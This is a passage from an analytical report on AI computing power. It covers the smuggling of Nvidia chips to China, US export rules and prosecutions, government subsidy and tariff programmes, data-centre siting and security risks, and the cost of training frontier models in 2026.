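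By tracing individual shipments, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures.

Other researchers have reached somewhat lower totals. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025 to that figure, for a total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total is 47% higher in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips, because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were the newest models. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk's total and Epoch AI's resale model both build on the think tank's estimate. They can also change a lot with new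 evidence. After news of the Supermicro case, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

None of these estimates covers 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have since disrupted several large smuggling operations, but high prices in China have made smuggling more profitable.

### What restricted chips cost in China

In the cases Epoch AI collected from 2024 and 2025, dealers usually charged 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker sold 4,800 chips worth $180 million for $230 million, a markup of only 28%.

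Premiums now seem to be higher. By the end of October 2026, a seller on the mainland was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Blackwell servers were on offer for more than 20 million yuan (roughly $3 million). If these also held eight chips, their price was over five times the median asking price for a B300 server on the open market.

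These are asking prices from one source, and buyers may have paid less. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites an October procurement result from a university, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each. The server costs some $110,000 per chip, but that price includes other parts.

Even $110,000 can be a rational price. Spread over five years at 80% use, it comes to about $3.20 an hour, less than half the late-November rent for an H200. By this estimate, a buyer who expected rents to stay high could save money. But Nvidia doesn't service smuggled clusters, so the buyer has to find someone else to repair them.

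Public rental indices don't separate Chinese customers from others, so it is unclear whether they pay a premium to rent abroad.

### Renting in South-East Asia and elsewhere

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting about 1 million H100e abroad, more than they got from any other single source. Renting gave them access to Blackwell chips that they couldn't buy.

Most of this capacity is in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk started with large sites that serve Chinese companies, the biggest of which is a cluster for ByteDance, run with Oracle, in Johor, Malaysia. It then used tender documents and news reports to add projects by Tencent and Alibaba, and smaller amounts in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. Finally, it multiplied the total to allow for unreported rentals. The four largest American cloud providers declined to say how much of their compute serves Chinese firms. The estimate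 could therefore be wrong by several hundred thousand H100e in either direction.

It is also out of date. If the rented stock grew as fast as the world's after the spring, it was well above 1.5 million H100e by November. Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market.

Long-distance delays should matter little for large training runs, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. A developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and collect results. So the delay is not a convincing reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese developers can use these chips for such runs. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. Distance would matter more for some services, since each user has to wait for the answer.

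### What the November rule could take away

The new American rule sets a limit of about 758 H100e per data centre, so Chinese firms would have to spread a million H100e over more than 1,300 unconnected sites to stay below it. Nearly all of the overseas capacity therefore depends on licences, except what companies use for recommender systems.

If BIS refused every licence, Chinese companies would lose up to 36% of the compute in ChinaTalk's table. If it refused half, they would lose about 18%. The actual loss should be smaller, because of the exemption and because some of the rented chips are in the United States, where a rule about overseas data centres doesn't apply. But the lost chips would be among the newest that Chinese developers have, and much harder to replace than the same number of H100e from Huawei.

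The chips would stay where they are, and their owners would look for other tenants, which would be difficult for companies that built mainly for Chinese customers. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI compute in the region, especially in Malaysia (박지은, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준*). Malaysia is considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. Singapore's government is still studying the rule's effects (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

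### Prosecutions and the limits of enforcement

American prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases, but the allegations about most of the chips remain unproven. The Supermicro indictment covers $2.5 billion of servers and specifically alleges that $510 million of them reached China in April and May 2025. One smaller case ended in a plea deal over 1,776 H100s, about 0.3% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

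The Megaspeed case shows how slowly the government can act. US officials began investigating the company in 2024, and in May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 2026, when it also added six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these were the first additions to the list in 13 months. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

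BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, did not state that Megaspeed had diverted any chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The listing affects new purchases of any American technology, but it can't recover chips that have already gone missing.

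BIS has also had to spend time approving sales. Kessler pressed staff to speed up licences for H200s, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The November rule will add applications from data centres in many countries, and BIS will need to check who their customers are. BIS took more than a year to list one well-known suspect, so it will struggle to make these checks quickly.

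### The congressional inquiry into Nvidia

Congress is trying to find out what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed and what the government told Nvidia. Both are relevant to whether Nvidia had "knowledge", in the legal sense, of any diversion.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from two House committees for 11 hours on 1 December. In a prepared statement, he said he believed that Nvidia had complied with the law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them, and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had accepted by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had reached China (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The committee's Republicans said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips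 Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped the sales.

Huang repeated the admission in public before the Senate Banking Committee two days later: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to server makers (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia maintains that it obeyed the rules, and a Justice Department official said that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

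Nvidia's strongest defence is that it acted before the government did. It says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, although BIS had neither put the company on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that an exporter needs a licence for a particular customer. But Nvidia stopped the sales only a month after investigators had asked for its records, so it had some warning that Megaspeed was under suspicion.

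Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee, has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all such letters since January 2025. If BIS formally warned Nvidia, the company's defence would be much weaker; otherwise, the department would have to explain why it didn't. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

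Huang also told senators about Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia system that helps verify where chips are. It could make physical smuggling easier to detect, but Huang conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is renting it. When Senator Andy Kim asked about cloud companies whose tenants might have links to China's military, Huang said that those tenants were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem.

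## What are governments doing to secure computing power?

Governments that want more compute, or a safer supply of it, mostly subsidise chip factories, tax imported chips, fund public computing centres, and make agreements that trade investment or political alignment for chips. Only public computing programmes can make compute cheaper for users within a year or two. The other measures change where companies make chips and who gets them first, and most of the largest projects have not opened yet.

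### Subsidies for chip factories

The United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Congress tried to change this with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion for factory subsidies.

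The most important case for AI is TSMC's site in Arizona. In 2024 the US government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants, about a tenth of the $65 billion the company then planned to spend there. TSMC has since raised its planned spending to $165 billion. Its first Arizona factory began mass production in late 2024, using a process that can make Nvidia's Blackwell processors.

TSMC planned that factory for about 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest dies, and a B300 needs two, so if the factory made nothing else, a year's output would be enough for

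$$\frac{20{,}000 \times 12 \times 60}{2} = 7.2 \text{ million chips}$$

before any losses to defects. If a third of the dies failed, 4.8 million chips would remain, compared with the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. In practice the factory also makes phone processors and other products. Since its AI dies still depend on Asian memory and packaging, the subsidy doesn't make the supply of finished chips much safer. It probably doesn't lower prices either, because the grant only covers part of the extra cost of building in the United States.

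### Tariffs on chips

The American tariff of January 2026, a 25% duty on some imported chips, does little to help domestic factories compete by making imports more expensive. It applies only to chips in two narrow bands of speed and memory bandwidth, around the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which Supply Chain Dive gives as the main examples. Chips for American data centres, research and start-ups are exempt. The tariff also lets the government take its share of H200 sales to China.

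In *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, Hsiao (2026) says the data centre exemption let $143.2 billion of computer processing units enter the United States almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. But much of that was probably Blackwell hardware, which is too fast for either of the speed bands the tariff covers, so ending the exemption would matter much less than widening the tariff.

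The US government may still broaden its chip tariffs. The January proclamation proposes a second phase with broader tariffs at a "significant" rate and lower duties for companies that invest in American production. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would pay nothing and that others should expect duties, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The Commerce Department was due to give the president a report on data centre chips by 1 July but had not published one by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). In November the government left semiconductors out of its new tariffs on industries it accuses of overproduction because the separate chip tariff already covers them, according to 안 (2026) in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. It has also put off extra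 tariffs on Chinese chips until at least mid-2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* (2025).

A full 25% tariff on AI servers would add $17,000 per chip to the cost of the B300 server in the earlier example. Spread over five years, that is about $0.49 per rented hour, on top of a cost of $4.24. At late-November rents, owners would have had to absorb most of the increase because they were already charging as much as customers would pay. Users would pay more later if the tariff discouraged companies from building new capacity.

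Estimates differ on how much a tariff would discourage companies from building data centres in America. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include several cloud companies, estimates that a 25% tariff on data centres would cost the American economy $90 billion a year, and expects companies to cancel, delay or move about $450 billion of planned capacity. The annual cost is plausible, because 25% of imports at the early 2026 rate would be $72 billion a year. The $450 billion is harder to believe, because *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, estimates that a 20% tariff on Taiwanese servers, with buyers paying 60% of the tariff, would reduce the lifetime value of an American data centre by less than 2%.

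### Agreements that trade investment or alignment for chips

The United States and Taiwan announced a "tariffs-for-investment" agreement the day after the chip tariff proclamation, according to the National Law Review. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to provide the same amount in credit guarantees. In return, a company building an American chip factory can import 2.5 times its planned capacity free of the chip tariff during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity once the factory opens. This exemption is worth little now because the tariff covers so few chips, and its value depends on the possibility of a broader tariff.

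The Gulf agreements of May 2025 offer access to chips rather than lower tariffs. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes the relationship as "asymmetric interdependence". The United States gets energy and fast construction, and the Gulf states get technology they can't buy anywhere else.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to build the largest AI campus outside the United States, with a capacity of 5 gigawatts. If it were filled with GB300s, it would hold about 6 million H100e, more than Google owned worldwide at the end of 2025. Its first large tenant is to be Stargate UAE, a project of the Emirati company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank.

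Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain announced several deals at once, including several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, a $10 billion, 500-megawatt project with AMD, and a $5 billion "AI zone" with Amazon, according to Energy Connects' *AI infrastructure is an energy decision before it is a technology decision*.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department initially authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. That is about 88,000 H100e per company, or 1.5% of what the full Emirati campus could hold. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* reports that Microsoft's $15.2 billion programme in the UAE and xAI's 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia were still under construction in spring 2026.

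While chips are scarce, these agreements mostly change where they go. For example, a GB300 sent to Abu Dhabi in 2026 is unavailable to buyers in Texas or Frankfurt.

### Public computing programmes

The European Union wants to support up to five "AI gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 AI chips each, and plans a €20 billion fund to attract private money. If all five were built and used GB300s, their 500,000 chips would provide 1.25 million H100e. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with more computing power than that in the third quarter of 2026.

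The programme is also slow. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December, the Abilene site was running an estimated 100,000 GB200s, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals, which it then delayed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that nobody had started construction under the programme as of June 2026.

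India subsidises chip rental instead of building data centres. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about $1.2 billion, private companies own the chips and the government pays up to 40% of the rental price for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips, against an original target of 10,000, at an average of 65 rupees (about 75 cents) an hour. That average covers chips of very different speeds, so it isn't directly comparable with the $3 an hour for an H100. If the chips average one H100e each, they make up only around 0.2% of the world's stock, but university groups can already use them.

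India also offers a 20-year tax holiday to foreign data centre operators that serve customers worldwide. It could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a single 100-megawatt site, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The same sum would subsidise about 23,000 chips at 50 cents an hour each for five years. The tax holiday may bring far more hardware to India, but it doesn't reserve any for Indian users.

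The table separates what governments and companies have announced from what they have funded or approved, and from what is running.

| Project | Announced | Funded or approved | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | $165 billion of investment | Up to $6.6 billion in US grants | First factory, since late 2024 |
| UAE campus | 5 gigawatts | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 (November 2025) | Stargate UAE under construction in spring 2026 |
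| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips, 500 megawatts with AMD | Up to 35,000 GB300s (November 2025) | xAI site under construction in spring 2026 |
| EU gigafactories | Up to five, with 100,000 chips each | €20 billion fund planned | None, and no construction by June 2026 |
| IndiaAI Mission | At least 10,000 chips | About $1.2 billion for the whole programme | About 38,000 chips by late 2025 |
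| South Korea | Sites of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt | Unclear | No major publicly known AI site by June 2026 |

Gigawatt-scale plans announced in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total almost 24 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. By comparison, the whole world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026.

### Why cheap power attracts so few data centres

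Many countries with cheap electricity hope to export compute as others export oil or gas. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, tests this idea with a trade model covering 85 countries. In the model, each country can produce a limited amount of compute, at a cost that depends on its electricity, hardware and data centres. Two further costs then depend on who is buying. One is the delay of sending data over a long distance, and the other is a "sovereignty premium", the extra cost of relying on a country that the buyer doesn't trust. In simplified form, the cost to a buyer in country *k* of compute from country *j* is

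$$\text{delivered cost} = c_j \times (1 + \ell_{jk}) \times (1 + s_{jk})$$

where *c* is the production cost, *ℓ* the cost of delay and *s* the premium.

Hardware makes up about 90% of the production cost and has much the same price everywhere, so production costs differ between countries by only 12% to 20%. Suppose a country with cheap power can produce a GPU-hour for $2.00, and a German buyer's home cost is $2.30. If delay adds 3% and distrust 15%, the imported hour costs $2.37, which is more than the home cost. In Lokshin's results, distrust among buyers in rich countries removes nearly all the export potential of the low-cost developing countries.

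Financing costs have a similar effect. A local operator in a developing country may pay 10 percentage points more for capital than an American hyperscaler does. Lokshin calculates that this adds about $0.29 per GPU-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. The earlier worked example gives the same figure for an H100 server, and it would be about $0.56 for a B300, which costs nearly twice as much to install.

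The size of the sovereignty premium is the weakest part of the model because nobody can observe it directly, but actual investment fits the result. Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest potential producer, has only 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them, though its lack of infrastructure may also explain some of this. Malaysia, India and Brazil have middling costs but attract the most foreign investment in data centres among developing countries.

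Lokshin's cost ranking also assumes that prices just cover costs. In late 2026 a B300 rented for more than twice its cost, so investors had more reason to worry about how soon the chips could start earning than about a 15% difference in cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. In their model, the American site is worth about $10 billion. Opening it a year late costs $543 million, while doubling the price of its electricity costs $441 million.

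The time from approval to first operation ranges from about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States to 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These differences largely determine the ranking, in which the UAE comes first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany comes last. An extra year of delay would move the United States from second place to fifth.

The finding that speed matters is more reliable than the exact ranking, partly because some of the timelines come from announced projects. Rents matter even more than delay. The model assumes a GB200 rents for $10 an hour, and a 5% change in revenue changes the site's value by about 8.5%, nearly as much as an 18-month delay does. If rents fall well below their late-2026 level, being early will be worth less and cheap power will be worth relatively more.

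This weakens the case for subsidising data centres' electricity. An owner whose site can open quickly probably doesn't need the money, and a subsidy doesn't help a site that is still waiting for a grid connection. Data centres in the Netherlands can wait up to ten years for one. The United Kingdom's "AI Growth Zones" target such delays, which are the larger problem, and promise to connect data centres there up to five years sooner.

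### Build, pool or rely on others

A country without a frontier developer can build its own capacity, pool resources with other countries, or rely on American or Chinese suppliers.

At the earlier example's price of $78,000 per chip, a country that bought 100,000 B300s would spend $7.8 billion, not including the cost of the building. The chips would provide about 250,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2026 if that stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. To keep that share, the country would have to add 400,000 H100e in 2027.

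Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, argues that most countries don't know what they would do with this compute. Leicht sets out four possible goals, each of which needs different chips and different security:

- running particular AI systems that are too sensitive, urgent or important to run abroad, such as those that manage a power grid
- running all the AI that the country uses
- training specialised models, for example on military or industrial data
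- training frontier models

A country could also aim to export compute, but Leicht suggests that it would need about 5% of the world's supply to have the influence of a major oil producer. That would have been 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, and would be about 2.6 million a year later. Most of the national projects Leicht looked at aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100e and had no plan that matched any of these goals.

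Leicht wrote in 2025, when rental prices were falling, that renting out small amounts of compute was a poor business, but a government that bought H200s then could have rented them out at a large profit in 2026. Even so, the purchase would not have given it a secure supply of compute. Leicht is right that even a country able to run all its own AI would still have to import new chips and new models.

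Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that a loose coalition of democracies pool their resources. The United States would supply chips and models, and its allies would contribute power, land, capital and their own parts of the supply chain. Canada has hydroelectricity, for example, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. The members would approve one another's investments faster and share safety rules. They might also get preferential access to American chips. The Trump administration's Pax Silica initiative, whose launch declaration Yew and Creasey (2026) quote, has a similar aim for minerals and manufacturing, but so far includes little about data centres.

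Electricity is the strongest argument for pooling resources, because the United States, its major allies and India together generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone. The weak point is trust, because allies that plan around access to American chips have to assume that future presidents will maintain it. The AI Diffusion Rule offered 18 close allies nearly unrestricted access to chips in January 2025, and the next administration dropped the rule within months.

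Pooling within Europe would reduce that risk, but the gigafactories show that it can be slow. Europe 2031 estimates that the continent has about 5% of the world's AI compute and expects that share to be only slightly higher in 2031, even though capacity grows from 2 gigawatts to almost 21. Reaching 15% would take a much larger programme, and most of the extra sites would not open until 2030 or 2031.

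Renting from American companies is the cheapest and quickest option for most users. But a foreign government or company could cut off access, and countries can't stockpile AI output as they do oil. China is not yet a real alternative for hardware because it can't make enough chips for itself, but a country can run Chinese open-weight models on American chips. A sensible compromise for many governments would be to own enough secure capacity for the few services that can't tolerate an interruption, and rent the rest.

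### What a host government controls

A government that hosts a foreign company's data centre can shut it down much more easily than it can use it for its own purposes. If Microsoft builds one in Kenya, Kenya can tax it, inspect it, require some data to stay in the country and, in a crisis, cut off its electricity. But Kenya can't make Microsoft install newer chips or give Kenyan users priority over customers who have already booked capacity. Models running there soon fall behind if their developers stop sending updates. American export rules can also restrict how the owner uses chips that are already abroad.

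In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish what a country's companies do from what takes place on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine of the 137 elements they identify in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four are supplied from within Vietnam. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither a company's nationality nor the location of its activity is enough on its own to establish government control.

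Hosting data centers still gives a country some leverage. A company that has spent billions on a site will negotiate before abandoning it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a few percent of the world's supply would be enough to impose real costs if a country could credibly threaten to switch it off. But a country could probably use that threat only once, since suppliers would be reluctant to send it more chips afterward.

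### The security risks of building abroad

American officials worry about the opposite, that host countries will have too much control. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes several risks. Spies or insiders could steal a model's weights or sabotage its training. Local law could force a company to hand over data. A host could use its data centres as leverage in a dispute, and an enemy could attack them.

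In March 2026 Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. AGSI reports a second strike on Amazon's operation in Bahrain in April. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that data centres in the United States are also vulnerable to drones and cyberattacks. They are, however, much further from Iran.

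Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short war would leave a data centre in the UAE worth 1.7% less than one in the United States, and a long war 7.8% less. These estimates may be too low, because they are based on war insurance that costs 0.5% to 1% of the investment each year. The same report cites a price of $5 million for $100 million of cover after the fighting began, or 5%.

Theft is harder to assess, because successful spies leave little evidence. The Cipher Brief reports that critics of the Gulf agreements worry China could gain access to chips or data there. One possible answer is to train frontier models only in the United States and close allies, and to use sites elsewhere to serve customers, since serving benefits more than training from being close to users. This would protect unfinished models and research, but it wouldn't remove the risk of theft, because every site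 that runs a model needs a full copy of its weights.

Larger sites also concentrate more risk in one place. Losing a 100-megawatt data centre would be expensive for its owner, but losing a full 5-gigawatt campus would destroy as much compute as some of the largest technology companies own, and replacing it could take years while chips and transformers are scarce. Spreading the same capacity over several countries would reduce that risk and give each host country less leverage, though every additional site would need its own guards, grid connection and security checks.

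## What does it cost to train a frontier model, and who can pay?

At October 2026 prices, renting enough H100s to train a model with 10²⁶ operations cost about $190 million. Many large companies and most rich countries could pay that, but very few could pay for everything else a leading developer does. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). That would pay for about 50 such training runs.

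### A run of 10²⁶ operations

By the six-operations rule of thumb, 10²⁶ operations could train a model with 450 billion parameters on 37 trillion tokens. At 40% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed, which is 990 trillion operations per second, the run takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{990 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 3{,}600} \approx 70 \text{ million GPU-hours}$$

The earlier figure of 35 million hours is based on 8-bit numbers. Lower precision can halve the cost, but it also adds rounding errors that can spoil the training, so 16 bits is the safer assumption for a budget. If the chips ran at only 30% of their rated speed, the run would take 94 million hours.

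The table shows what the same run would cost at several of the rents given earlier. The B300 rows use 28 million hours, on the assumption that the chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

| Chip and price | Dollars per GPU-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | $119 million |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | $165 million |
| H100, completed rentals, October 2026 | 2.74 | $192 million |
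| H100, late November 2026 | 2.95 | $207 million |
| H100 from a hyperscaler, spring 2026 | 7.40 | $519 million |
| B300, late November 2026 | 10.85 | $305 million |
| B300, cost to its owner | 4.24 | $119 million |

At late-November rental prices, the training run would cost almost 50% more on B300s than on H100s. But a company that owned its B300s would pay about 60% less than one that rented them, which helps explain why the largest developers want to own their hardware.

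A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish the run in about a month, and a cluster of 20,000 would take 21 weeks. With 760 chips, roughly the number at which the November export rule starts to apply, it would take more than ten years.

A developer can rarely rent 100,000 connected chips for just one month. A one-year contract at the March price would cost $2.1 billion, so the developer needs enough other work to fill the remaining eleven months. Chips also break down. If 9% fail each year, a cluster that size loses about 25 a day, and each failure can interrupt the whole run and erase the progress made since the model was last saved.

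### Why the final run is a small part of the budget

OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About half of its 2025 compute went to research and development, and the other half to serving users. A $190 million training run would have been little more than 2% of the research and development half.

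Most of that research compute probably goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments used more compute than its final training runs in 2024, and sees the same pattern at other developers. Before a large run, researchers decide how to arrange the model's parameters, which text to include and which skills to train. They test ideas on small models and then on larger ones, because a method that works at one size can fail at the next. Some large runs fail too, and developers rarely disclose what those cost.

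Anthropic's accounts look similar. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development, according to the prospectus for its planned share sale, cited in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Less than a third went to serving customers. Half of the $8.9 billion would pay for 23 training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

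Generating data also takes compute. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts many problems, and training then favours the kinds of attempt that scored well. Producing those attempts is inference, which is constrained by memory, so the chips may run well below the 40% assumed above. Developers also use existing models to write or grade training material.

A rival could rent the same chips as Anthropic, but it would also have to pay researchers who know how to use them. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, including about $9.8 billion for compute and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The remaining amount, about $5.7 billion, covered salaries, sales and everything else.

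Serving users eventually takes more operations than training the model did. Inference takes a third as many operations per token as training, so for a model trained on 37 trillion tokens, the two totals are equal once it has processed 111 trillion tokens for users. But serving users also brings in money. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A developer with few users has to get its research budget from investors, a parent company or a government.

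### Anthropic's runs under 10²⁶

Until December 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how large Anthropic's training runs were. That month, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

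Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. The company has a reason to appear efficient just before selling shares, but it also has a reason to keep such numbers secret. It had made a similar claim in March 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10²⁶-operation model (quoted in Willison, 2025). At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

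The new statement covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to a clarification by McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The statement applies only to "most" models, so some could be larger. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest released models, the Fable series, exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Nesov's figure for the first of them, 3 × 10²⁶ operations, would cost about $580 million at $2.74 an hour. Nesov also guesses that a run delayed until January 2027 will take 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would cost about $2.9 billion at the same rate. These are one forum user's estimates, and Nesov had just lowered some earlier ones because of the disclosure.

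The size of a training run is a poor guide to the model's capability. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 to 149. Reinforcement learning probably explains most of the difference, although Anthropic didn't test all the models under the same conditions.

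This causes trouble for laws that define powerful models by their training compute. Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported California's AI safety bill SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. A training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $19 million. About 3,000 H100s could finish it in 14 weeks, so backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters would miss dangerous projects. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which nobody outside the companies knows.

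### Why efficiency makes it cheaper to follow than to lead

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute. The table applies that rate to a model that first took 10²⁶ operations to train, with rents held at $2.74.

| Years after the first model | Operations needed | Cost of the run |
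|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $192 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $32 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $5.3 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | $0.9 million |

At this rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 15 months, so lowering a legal threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset only that much progress.

Matching an old model gets cheaper very quickly, but the leader usually has a better one by then. Suppose two developers both have the newest methods, and one has ten times as much compute. Better algorithms help both, but the developer with more compute can still train the more capable model. The other reaches the leader's present level about 15 months later, or longer if the leader's budget keeps growing. Leading is expensive because of how much rivals spend, and efficiency gains that everyone shares don't change that.

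Anthropic's spending suggests that efficiency gains have not made it cheaper to lead. Its final training runs mostly stayed under 10²⁶ operations in 2026, yet its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, by You's estimate. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. If leading had become cheaper, these budgets should have grown more slowly or fallen. Instead, the companies used the savings on each run to do more experiments, train more models and serve more people.

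Small developers, such as universities, may also get less than the full sixfold gain, because many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token. In this example, the design improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but fourfold in one of 10²⁵.

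Finding better algorithms takes compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two inputs combine:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

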